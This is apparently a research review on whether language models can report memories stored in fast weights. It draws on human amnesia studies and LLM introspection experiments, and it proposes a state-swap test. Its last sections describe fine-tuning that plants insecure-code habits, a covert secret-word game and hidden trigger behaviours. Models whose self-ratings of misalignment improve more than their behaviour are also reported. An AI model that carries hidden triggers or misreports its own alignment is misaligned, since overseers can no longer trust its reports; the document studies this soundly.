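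The best-known case is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. Surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat severe epilepsy. *Memory, modelling and Marr* recounts that afterwards he could hold information for only a few minutes and could not form new long-term memories. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he did not remember the task or find it familiar.

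*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* disputes the usual reading of this result. The experimenters explained the task to H.M. in words every time, and he used the explanation. His drawing therefore depended partly on knowledge he could have stated while drawing, though he couldn't report the practice.

H.M. had trouble with new facts as well as past events. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* describes a study in which Gabrieli and colleagues tried to teach him eight rare words, such as "quotidian" and "manumit". They tested him only on the meanings, not on whether he remembered the lessons. Healthy people needed 7.3 trials on average. H.M. had learned none of the words when the researchers stopped after 20 trials, and they estimated he would have needed 335.

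The psychologist Larry Squire divided long-term memory into declarative and nondeclarative kinds. Declarative memory covers facts and events that people can recall and state. Nondeclarative memory appears only as a change in performance. It includes skills, habits, conditioned responses and priming, in which an earlier encounter with something makes it easier to process or produce. Declarative memory depends on the hippocampus and the regions around it, which H.M.'s operation damaged, while the nondeclarative kinds depend on other parts of the brain. Neuroscientists generally think that both declarative and nondeclarative memories last because synapses change. If so, storing a memory in connection strengths does not by itself prevent a person from reporting it.

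### Dissociations and the sensitivity of the report

Graf, Squire and Mandler (1984), in *The Information That Amnesic Patients Do Not Forget*, showed lists of words to amnesic patients and to people with normal memory. Later they presented the first three letters of each word, which could also begin many other words. The patients produced as many words from the list as the others did when asked for the first word that came to mind, but they did worse than the others when asked to use the letters to recall the list.

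Studying a list changed the patients' completions by a normal amount, but they could deliberately recall little of it. This is a dissociation, and better cues in one test can't explain it, because both tests used the same letters and differed only in their instructions.

The standard objection is that the report test may be less sensitive than the behavioral test. Suppose a memory trace needs a strength of 1 to influence a completion and a strength of 3 to be recalled. A trace of strength 2 will then produce priming without recall, even though there is only one memory and nothing blocks access to it. Shanks and St. John (1994), in a review of research on unconscious learning, set two conditions for ruling this out. The report test must cover the information that drives the behavior, and it must be sensitive enough to detect whatever the person consciously knows.

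One answer is to look for a manipulation that moves the two measures in opposite directions. Jacoby (1983) had people either read a word or produce it themselves, for example "cold" as the opposite of "hot". Later they were better at recognizing the words they had produced, but better at identifying briefly flashed words if they had read them. No single memory strength can explain this pattern, because each kind of word would have to be both stronger and weaker than the other. The pattern could still come from one store that the two tests use in different ways, which is the possibility that matters most for fast weights.

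Another answer is to use a task in which conscious knowledge counteracts the effect. Debner and Jacoby (1994) flashed a word, then gave people its first letters and asked them to complete these with any *other* word. After a long flash, people avoided the flashed word. After a very short one, they gave it more often than people who had not been shown it, so the word influenced them even though they would have excluded it had they known about it.

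Small samples can also easily make a weak but real ability to report look like none. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2016) pooled the awareness tests from many studies of one kind of visual learning. Most of the studies had found no awareness, but together the participants did better than chance on the tests.

### A memory in short-lived synaptic changes

H.M.'s skill lasted for days, whereas working memory, the closest biological counterpart of fast weights, holds information for seconds while a person uses it. Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks (2008) proposed in *Synaptic Theory of Working Memory* that synapses could hold this information between bursts of firing. Neuroscientists had long assumed that neurons keep it by firing continuously.

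Their model uses two numbers for each synapse: u, the share of its available transmitter that it releases at a spike, and x, the share of its transmitter that is available. The synapse's effective strength is proportional to u times x. Each spike changes both:

u ← u + U (1 − u)

x ← x − u x

Between spikes, u falls back toward its resting value U, and x returns to 1. With U = 0.2, the product of u and x is 0.2 at rest. Three spikes in quick succession raise u to about 0.59 but reduce x to about 0.13, so the product drops to 0.08 and the synapse is briefly weaker. But in the model, x recovers with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, while u decays more slowly, with a time constant of 1.5 seconds. After 0.6 seconds of silence, x is back to 0.96 and u is still 0.46, so the product is 0.44, more than twice its resting value. If a burst of input then reaches all the neurons equally, the group that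 was recently active responds most strongly, and the memory returns as activity.

The value of u depends only on the sending neuron, so all its outgoing synapses change together. In a matrix, this would multiply all the entries in a column by the same number. The model can therefore mark which of several familiar patterns was active a moment ago, but the connections that make up each pattern must already exist. The outer product v kᵀ in a fast-weight write can instead link a key to a value it has never occurred with.

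Synaptic changes that depend on both the sending and receiving cells come closer to this. Irie and Gershman suggest that fast weights could correspond to the strength of AMPA receptors, proteins that carry most of the rapid signals between neurons and can change within seconds when the two cells are active together. They call their account speculative and treat the changes in transmitter release as a separate, even faster mechanism.

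*Progressive overfilling of readily releasable pool underlies short-term facilitation* provides some direct evidence for such short-term strengthening, measured between neurons in the rat prefrontal cortex. Reducing the protein synaptotagmin 7 abolished the strengthening and also made it harder for the animals to learn to fear a signal that came some time before a shock. MIT News describes animal recordings in which a decoder read the remembered information accurately when neurons fired a lot, but not during the delay, when they fired less.

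A later model by Mongillo and Tsodyks, described in *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory*, adds a slower synaptic process that leaves a trace of when each item arrived. The model predicts that disrupting this process would damage memory for the order and timing of items but not memory for the items themselves.

### Pinging the brain

Recordings of the brain's electrical activity don't measure synaptic strengths, so a memory held only in synapses should not show up in them. Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working memory guided behaviour*, looked for such a memory with a method they compare to sonar. Thirty people memorized the angles of two striped patterns, and a cue then showed which angle would be tested. While they waited for the test, a bright, irrelevant image flashed on the screen. The image was the same on every trial, so any systematic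 difference in the brain's response to it had to come from the state the brain was already in.

From that response, a decoder could recover the angle of the cued pattern between about 150 and 400 milliseconds after the flash. It could not recover the other pattern, which people were free to forget. People also did better on trials where the decoder recovered the cued pattern well. In a second experiment, 19 people had to remember both patterns and knew which test would come first. The pattern needed for the second test faded from the ordinary recording, but both patterns could be decoded from the response to the flash. In fast-weight notation, the flash acts as a fixed query q, and the experimenter learns about W by comparing W q across trials.

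Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, used a magnetic pulse to make neurons under the skull fire. People memorized two items, each from a different category (faces, words or directions of motion). A first cue selected one item for the next test, but a second cue might select the other. In brain scans, evidence for the uncued item fell to the level of a category that had not appeared. A pulse two to three seconds after the first cue briefly made the uncued item decodable from brain activity again. After the second cue, when the unselected item would not be tested again, the pulse had no such effect. In a further experiment, the pulse made people more likely to mistake the uncued item for the one they were supposed to match.

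In both studies, people could report the silent item accurately as soon as they were tested on it. "Silent" therefore describes only what the recording picked up. Neither study shows memory guiding behavior without being reported, although both are easily mistaken for examples of it.

It is also uncertain how silent these memories are. Rose and colleagues' decoder identified only an item's category, so it could detect that a face was in memory but not which face. The item's relevance also changed with the time it had spent in memory, a confound that Fulvio and Postle (2020) set out to remove in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*. In *Effects of TMS on the Decoding and Electrophysiology of Priority*, Fulvio and Postle (2026) repeated the pulse experiment with 12 people, whereas one of the original experiments had only six. The uncued item again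 became decodable at the moment of the pulse. But an item that people no longer needed also became decodable about a second later, and before the pulse, decoding was at chance even for the cued item. Fulvio and Postle also cite several newer studies that found an active trace of the uncued item without any pulse, sometimes in a form opposite to that of the cued one.

Barbosa and colleagues have proposed that a flash may only reduce noise in the brain's activity, making an existing weak signal easier to detect, without reading out synapses. *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout* tested this by varying the stimuli, and found better readout when they matched in a feature irrelevant to the task. A general reduction in noise would not obviously produce that result. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states*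 still describes the physiology as unclear and uses the more cautious word "quiescent" instead of "silent".

### Remembering a square that nobody saw

A memory guides behavior without being reported when people deny having the information but still use it. In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017) flashed a small square in one of 20 positions and followed it immediately with a mask, a second image that makes the first hard to see. After 2.5 to 4 seconds, 17 people had to indicate where the square had been and rate how well they had seen it. When they gave the lowest rating, "not seen", they still chose the exact position 22.4 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent expected by chance. After the longest delay, they did so on 21.1 percent of these unseen trials. When they reported seeing the square, they chose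 the exact position 69.1 percent of the time.

Trübutschek and colleagues recorded magnetic signals from the brain to test two ordinary explanations: people may have glimpsed the square on some trials and mislabeled it as unseen, or they may have guessed a position at once and consciously remembered the guess. When people had seen the square, certain brain rhythms weakened throughout the delay. On unseen trials the rhythms stayed about the same as when there had been no square, even when people answered correctly. The recordings also gave no sign of the position people were going to choose until the response screen appeared, whereas a remembered guess should have shown up earlier. A simulated network with short-term synaptic changes behaved similarly. Near a critical mask strength, it had bursts of activity during the delay on about half the trials and none on the rest, but recall was above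 chance in both cases.

*Working Memory and Consciousness* objects that "unseen" rests entirely on people's own ratings, and someone with a very faint impression might reasonably choose the lowest rating. Overall, participants could tell trials with a square from trials without one far better than chance, although those who were better at this were not reliably better at locating unseen squares. The reply based on brain recordings depends on the absence of certain signals in a small group, and Trübutschek and colleagues want to see it replicated. *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory* (Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene, 2019) extended the behavioral finding to two positions and their order, with 38 people and a 2.5-second delay. "Unseen" still depended on subjective visibility in that study.

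The result also depends on which answer counts as the report. People who said they had not seen a square often picked the right position when forced to choose one. A researcher who asked only whether they had seen the square would conclude that the information was unavailable to them.

### Confident reasons that are wrong

People who can't observe the cause of a choice seldom say so. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe shoppers who judged which of four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, was best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

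In another of their studies, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this one raised the share of answers they were meant to suggest (here Tide) from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they did not know that the pairs had affected their answers. They explained their choice by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

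Nisbett and Wilson argued that people infer such reasons from general ideas about what usually causes what. In support, they found that outsiders who only read about a situation tended to name the same causes as the people in it. A plausible explanation can therefore be correct even if the person giving it has no access to the process it explains. Newell and Shanks (2014) dispute the stocking example. If shoppers inspected the pairs from left to right and tended to favor the last one they looked at, position affected their choice only through how they compared quality, and they did talk about quality.

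### From people to language models

These studies show that a system can use a memory and still fail to report it, so the same outcome in a language model would not be paradoxical. They give little reason to think that storage in weights causes the failure, because people can report facts that are probably stored in their synapses, as well as working memories that leave no visible neural activity. The failure is more likely to occur between retrieving the memory and producing the answer. For fast weights, this includes the queries a question produces and the layers that process the result.

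We can't infer from the human evidence how often memory guides a language model's behavior without being reported. H.M. lost a part of the brain that declarative memory depends on, and no one has found a corresponding part in a language model, where the same layers produce both the behavior and the report. People with normal memory may be a better comparison for an intact model, but the evidence that memory influences their behavior without being reported is weaker and more disputed.

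A model's denial is also weaker evidence than a person's. Researchers had reason to believe H.M. when he said he had never seen the mirror task, because he had learned words like "remember" by using them about his own life, and he spoke accurately about other things. A language model learns these words from text by and about people, and developers often train it further on how to talk about itself. It can produce "I have no memory of that" because the sentence fits the conversation, whether or not its fast weights contain the memory. It can also give a detailed, correct account of what it remembers by guessing well, as Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders did. Neither kind of statement can count as evidence until someone shows that the model's answers change when only the stored content changes. The next section proposes a test based on this requirement.

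## What a self-report must satisfy, and how to test one about fast weights

Suppose a model reads "The meeting is on Tuesday", and the sentence later drops out of its attention window, so that only the fast weights hold a trace of it. When asked what it remembers, the model answers, "I seem to have read about Tuesday." This answer is true, but researchers disagree about what more it would take for it to count as introspection, and have proposed at least four definitions since 2025.

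### Four definitions applied to one answer

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give the most permissive definition. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects that state to the report. Google's Gemini did not meet this definition when it said it had read its poem about elephants aloud several times, since it has no means of reading aloud. It did meet the definition when it estimated its own temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a low temperature, Gemini correctly concluded that the setting was low, citing its consistent and focused responses. Comșa and Shanahan consider this a sufficient causal link because the temperature affected the text, which then affected the answer.

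The answer about Tuesday meets this standard if the stored trace caused it by any route. For example, the model might have kept suggesting Monday and Wednesday for a phone call, then inferred from its own suggestions that something was happening on Tuesday.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) objects that this standard is too easy to meet. If an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up, she can correctly say whether she has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads it. The paper therefore requires privileged access, meaning that the process behind the report must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The models' reports of their sampling temperature failed this test. Four models nearly always called their temperature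 high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text.

Whether the answer about Tuesday passes depends on what the third party can access. Someone who sees only the text still in the window can't know about Tuesday, so the model does better. An operator who kept the whole transcript can find the sentence with a text search, which takes far less compute than running the model. Anyone with access to the model could ask "When is the meeting?", get the answer "Tuesday" and conclude that the memory contains the day. The model's remark is then useful mainly to people who wouldn't have known to ask about a meeting.

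*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different description. It must be internal, which excludes inferences from the model's earlier output. The model must also have a metacognitive representation, meaning that it registers the fact about its state before or while describing it. Lindsey illustrates a failure of this last criterion with a model in which some neurons make the word "love" more likely. Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" because that has become the most likely word. The answer about Tuesday could come about in the same way. "I seem to have read about" is a natural start to an answer about memory, and the vector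 retrieved from the fast weights could then make "Tuesday" the most likely next word. Such an answer would be accurate, grounded and internal, but the model would not have recognized anything as a memory.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require privileged access and what they call second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation of another representation. They compare this to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on them, as well as use the values themselves. Accurate reports can't establish second-order computation, because a simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever some vector exceeds a certain length might detect interventions very reliably without monitoring anything. Similarly, a model might have learned to say "I seem to have read" whenever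 its memory returns a long vector. A researcher could test for this by making long vectors occur when there is no stored record and short ones when there is. They could also check whether the model uses the supposed second-order representation for anything else, such as hedging more when it relies on a faded entry. Singh and colleagues regard such evidence as stronger but still not conclusive.

Grounding matters most to someone who wants to find out what a model has stored. An answer that changes when the stored day changes is useful even if no second-order process produced it. The stricter requirements matter when the model has to distinguish what it read from prior knowledge and guesses, because "I seem to have read" is a claim about that distinction.

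### What models can report about their activations

Most of the evidence on grounding comes from concept injection, which Lindsey developed at Anthropic. Lindsey got a vector for "bread" by recording a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Adding this vector to the model's activations in a later conversation changes its internal state without changing the text. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly.

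Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. The versions of Claude in public use made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the result. Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then led to detection in only 9 of 100 trials.

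In one of the failures, the injected state influenced the answer in which the model denied detecting it. After an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to memory. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident, but when Lindsey had also added the vector for "bread" to its activations before the reply, it tended to accept the word as intended. So the model's answer depended on an earlier internal state, which a transformer can access only through its key-value cache.

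#### Content, or only that something is odd

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9 percent of trials, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent. Of its wrong answers, 74.8 percent were "apple". If the model had detected the content itself, its mistakes should have resembled the injected concept. They conclude that the models notice something unusual and then guess what it is, much as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects made up reasons for their choices. Even the reports of an injection need careful interpretation, because at one of the settings where detection worked best, Qwen also said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

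*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection and identification to largely different layers, which supports the split between them. It also shows that detection depends on training. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection about 42 percent of the time whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, has public checkpoints from each training stage. It could tell the two cases apart only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning on good answers alone did not produce this ability. Later training can also hide it. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false claims from 0 to 7.3 percent.

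Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more sensitivity to content. Their experiment is especially relevant here because it involved stored information. They added a concept vector while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed it before asking the question, so only the key-value cache retained a trace. With the injection, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 percent by default and 39.9 percent after reading a document on how a model might access such traces. Without it, the figures were 0.2 and 0.8 percent.

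When the model was asked to pick the concept from a list of nine, its internal predictions carried up to 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the right answer. They identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that a concept's vector may make its name more likely without any recognition. In either case, the model was vague about the cause. It identified the concept about as well when the prompt wrongly said that someone had fine-tuned its weights.

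Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish an injection from a strange prompt. In some trials they changed no activations but told the model it was obsessed with a certain topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections, often reported an injection in these trials too, and they still confused the two when "a manipulation of the text" was one of the options. The models may therefore detect irregularity in general. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* that noticing an irregularity with an internal cause meets Lindsey's criteria if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the state into words. In their own task the text never varied, and three smaller models had to say which of ten positions contained an injection. The models averaged 44 to 66 percent correct, compared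 with 10 percent by chance.

#### Information that the report leaves out

In other studies, an outside tool detected a change that the model failed to report. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. The score was the probability that a real intervention would get a higher rating than a sham, in which nothing changed. The models scored 0.5007, and guessing would score 0.5. A linear probe detected the same interventions with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent in another. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such changes did so almost perfectly, even when the activations were altered in directions it had not encountered in training.

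*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that an injected "pain" state changed a model's behavior and could still be decoded where the answer formed. But the model reported the state no more often than matched controls did, except in one case, where it did so 2.2 percentage points more often. After training, it could name the state without error.

Zou and colleagues offer one explanation for this. In their models, a small group of attention heads affects whether the model reports any change, and one or two heads in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal values, the models mostly stopped reporting a position, even though the later heads still supplied it.

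Such gaps can depend heavily on the setup, so one failed test is weak evidence that a model can't report something. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences contained a perturbation. Early in the model's training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3 percent of the time while the model answered at chance. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell to 37.7 percent when they introduced the same relative perturbation at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

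All these results concern activations in ordinary transformers. They show that models can report some internal changes that leave no mark in the text but miss many others, and that training strongly affects which changes they report.

### The argument that fast weights are out of reach

A case that models can't report their fast weights might go as follows:

1. Fast weights affect what the model outputs.
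2. The model has contact with its fast weights only through queries.
3. To report a memory, the model needs a representation of that memory in its activations.
4. A query returns stored content, not the fact that something is stored.

It would follow that a model can act on a fast-weight memory but can't report having one.

Fast weights clearly affect the output of TTT-Linear and of Larson's small network, but some LaCT models with attention did just as well without them. If fast weights don't influence a model's output, there is nothing to report, so any test has to start by measuring that influence.

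In most of these designs, though not in TTT-E2E, the model reaches its fast weights only through queries. That doesn't rule out reports, because an attention layer also reaches its key-value cache only through queries. If this prevented reports, no transformer could say what is in its context window. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues even got reports about a change that existed only in the cache, not in the text. Fast weights and the cache differ in how well a query can isolate one entry, but this affects how accurate a report can be more than whether one is possible.

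The claim about activations is true, since a model computes its next word from them. But the model's other behavior depends on activations too. If a stored memory of a meeting leads the model to avoid Tuesday, that memory must have affected the activations. In the argument, "a representation of that memory" must therefore mean something more than whatever makes the model avoid Tuesday.

In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Mamba models, which have no key-value cache. Their tool estimates which words an internal vector is likely to lead the model to say later. They used it to look for intermediate concepts that a task requires, both in the recurrent state and in the residual stream, the activations that pass from block to block. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tool scored 0.795 on Mamba-2's state and 0.460 on its activations for arithmetic problems.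 For correcting typing errors, the scores were 0.706 and 0.303. The state thus held content that could affect later words but was hard to find in the activations at that moment.

They also edited the state directly. In one task, the model had to name a member of a category, and editing only the state could shift its answer from, say, Canada toward Brazil. When a question required a further step, such as naming the language spoken in the country, the edited models often just gave the edited concept. Content that exists only in a recurrent state can therefore affect what a model says. The experiment did not test whether the model could tell that the content came from its state.

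A query to a simple matrix can return evidence that something is stored as well as the content itself, so the claim that queries return only content is, strictly speaking, false. After the first write in the earlier example, the matrix is [[2, 0], [1, 0]]. The query (1, 0) returns (2, 1), and the query (0, 1) returns (0, 0). The length of the result, about 2.2 for the first query and zero for the second, shows whether anything is stored under a matching key, and later layers could learn to use it. The output of softmax attention gives no such signal, because its shares always add up to one and it returns some average of the values even when nothing matches well.

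In a real model the signal would be less clear. After thousands of writes, almost every query returns something, and a long vector may come from one strong match or many weak ones. TTT-Linear also normalizes what its memory returns, which removes most of the information in the vector's length. But training could supply other signals, such as a mark in the stored values that shows their source. Preference training taught OLMo to tell altered activations from normal ones, and Ferrara's fine-tuning taught another model to do this almost perfectly. Nobody has shown the same for fast weights, although Kim and Kothari improved recall from them through training.

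The argument therefore doesn't prove its conclusion. But it gives a reason to expect poor reports from current models, since next-token prediction rarely rewards a model for distinguishing information it has stored from information it would have anyway.

### An experiment that could decide

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a language model can report content that exists only in its fast weights. The closest, Ramesh's *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026), studied deletion in Kimi Linear, which combines fast-weight layers with attention, as does its successor, Kimi K3. In 40 invented conversations, the model read an administrative record that an operator later wanted to remove. The model still gave the record's value in 33 conversations when told to forget it, but in none when Ramesh hid the record's entries in the attention cache.

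The record still affected the model. Someone who already suspected a value could ask three fixed questions and check the probability the model gave that value. This test scored 0.740 at distinguishing the edited model from one that had never read the record, where 0.5 is chance.

The probability of an answer is a more sensitive measure than the answer itself, so a weak memory would produce the same pattern as a memory that works without being reportable. The influence also may not have come from the fast weights, because the model had processed all the later text with the record present and still had access to the cache entries for that text.

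#### Delivering a fact through the fast weights alone

A better experiment would put the fact only in the fast weights. A researcher could write three conversations that are identical except for one sentence. In the first, that sentence says the meeting is on Tuesday; in the second, it says Thursday; in the third, it is a neutral remark of the same length. The model reads each conversation separately, followed by the same unrelated text. The researcher then keeps the neutral conversation and its cache but replaces its fast-weight state with the one from the Tuesday conversation, so nothing the model can attend to mentions a meeting.

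Replacing a whole state may transfer several properties at once, a drawback that *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes for similar swaps of activations in looped transformers. This is why the Thursday conversation is needed. If the model's answers change from Tuesday to Thursday along with the state, a general disturbance can't be the reason.

It might seem cleaner to transfer only the change that the sentence made when the model read it. Ramesh shows why this generally fails. For a delta-rule memory, each update has the form

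Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁Aₜ + bₜ

where A determines what happens to the old content and b is the new write. Both depend on the current activations, which depend in turn on what the memory already holds. Suppose, in a case with single numbers, that the state just after the sentence is 2, and would have been 1 without it. The difference is 1. Now let A be 1 for the next token in both cases, but let the model write 1 if it has read the sentence and 0 if it hasn't. The states become 3 and 1. Subtracting the saved difference from 3 leaves 2, which is not the state of a model that never read the sentence. The researcher therefore needs complete states from complete runs.

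#### Measuring influence and report

A tester can load the same saved state into many copies of the model, then ask one copy to suggest a day for a phone call and another to say what it remembers. Using separate copies matters because the question's tokens also write to the fast weights, which changes the memory.

Questions can disturb activations too. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate states such as happiness from 0 to 9 during a conversation, and compared the ratings with probe readings of the same states. Asking the question moved the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking about the length of the last reply. The question was meant to measure the state before it was asked, but the ratings followed the state afterward much more closely.

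The questions about memory should range from easy to demanding: which of the seven days the meeting is on, whether the model has read anything about a meeting, and whether its answer came from the conversation or is a guess. The researcher should record probabilities as well as the model's words, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signals in the middle layers that faded before the output. Behavior and report should also be scored the same way, so that a difference in sensitivity isn't mistaken for a dissociation, as in the human studies. One way is to measure how well an outsider can tell from each whether the model received the Tuesday or the Thursday state.

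Two controls are essential. In the sham condition, the researcher swaps in the state from another neutral conversation. This disturbs the model in roughly the same way but adds no meeting, so it shows how often the swap itself makes the model claim a memory. The other control is an observer model that sees only the text. It should be as similar to the tested model as possible, because an advantage over a very different observer could be due to the difference alone. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 models and found that a model's answers about grammar predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of very similar models. Their closest match was a model trained from another random start. With fast weights, the observer can have exactly the same slow weights and differ only in having the neutral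 state. It should also see the days the model suggests for the call, because offering Monday and Wednesday may reveal something about Tuesday.

If the model fails to report the meeting, the researcher can train it to report other facts from swapped states and then test it again on new ones. Training only on natural conversations would be less convincing. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), models learned to report internal signals, and training on direct interventions made "causal bypass" less common. Causal bypass occurs when a report relies on something correlated with the signal instead of the signal itself.

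| Does the choice of day follow the swapped state? | Does the report follow it? | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, and the model says it read the fact earlier | The model can report this memory, including its source |
| Yes | It names the day but can't tell memory from a guess | The content is available, but not the fact that it was stored |
| Yes | Only after training | A path to the report exists, and the original model doesn't use it |
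| Yes | No, even after training | The memory guides behavior without being reportable under these conditions |
| No | No | The fast weights hold too little to test |

As with the awareness tests in people, a failure to report would be convincing only after many trials. With 11,216 pairs of real and sham trials, Ferrara could rule out anything more than a tiny advantage over guessing. Tests of fast weights should be able to be as precise, since Kimi Linear is public and Ramesh has already rebuilt its complete internal state exactly, with a chosen sentence left out, in 80 conversations.

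## What fine-tuned models say, unaided, about what training changed

Fine-tuning also stores what a model has learned by changing its weights, and researchers have questioned fine-tuned models about themselves far more often than models with fast weights. The comparison is limited because developers fine-tune on hundreds or thousands of examples in many small steps, whereas a fast-weight layer usually updates its weights once for each token or chunk of a single text. Fine-tuning also affects every later conversation, and most of these experiments used it to teach a tendency, such as taking risks, rather than a single fact, such as the day of a meeting. All of the experiments changed slow weights, and none of the models had a separate component trained to describe weight changes.

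The change itself can still look like a fast-weight write. An adapter adds the product of two small matrices to a frozen matrix W. If the adapter has rank 1, these are a single column b and a single row aᵀ. For an input x, the layer then computes (apart from a scaling factor)

(W + b aᵀ) x = W x + b (a·x)

The added term b aᵀ is an outer product, like v kᵀ, but b and a result from many gradient steps rather than from a single token.

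### Tendencies that models can name

In January 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a tendency without naming it, then asked the models about that tendency. Some models had learned to prefer a gamble to a smaller, guaranteed reward, and could say that they were risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recounts that a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

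Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments with open models. They also repeated a game in which the model has to get a person to say a secret word without using the word itself or revealing the aim. Their questions included "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and "What word do you want the user to say?" The table gives the share of answers that they classed as self-aware:

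| What training taught | Rank-1 adapter in one layer | Larger adapter in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

Some of the questions offered only two answers, so a model could often answer correctly by chance. But when Bozoukov and colleagues pushed a model toward the wrong tendency of the first two, only 10 to 22 percent of its answers counted as self-aware. A single outer product in one layer can therefore change both a model's behavior and its description of itself.

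Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained adapters on Gemma 3 12B and found that an adapter often added nearly the same vector to the activations whatever the text. Replacing the adapter with a fixed vector worked about as well. In a model trained to make safe choices, this vector made words such as "cautious" more likely, along with words for "lower" or "reduce" in several languages. The researchers suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk and uses them for many purposes. In their view, training shifts the activations toward such a concept, which changes both the model's choices and the words it uses to describe itself.

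If so, the report is grounded, because the change that causes the behavior also causes the report. But the model need not have noticed anything about itself, as in Lindsey's example of a model that says it is thinking about "love" because that word has become likely. Bozoukov and colleagues also found no sign that the model has a general ability to describe itself. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had little in common, and removing one from the other barely affected the model's answers.

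A model's description of itself can also change to reflect a second round of fine-tuning. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on insecure code or wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models harmful in unrelated conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average rating of their own misalignment rose from 0.04 to 0.53, then fell to 0.19 after further training on secure code or correct answers.

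The ratings improved more than the behavior did. In the trivia models, that further training reduced self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14, but measured harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43. The original models' measured score was 0.07. The difference between ratings and behavior came mainly from the two smaller versions of GPT-4.1. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because the measured score used the worst of ten answers to each prompt. Even so, anyone who relied on the smaller models' ratings would have overestimated the repair.

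### Triggers and banned words

Models have more trouble describing a tendency that appears only under a certain condition. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when a trigger was present and to play safe otherwise. It did so almost perfectly on new examples. But when they asked it whether there was such a trigger, it did worse than before training. Betley and colleagues had gotten better results on this task.

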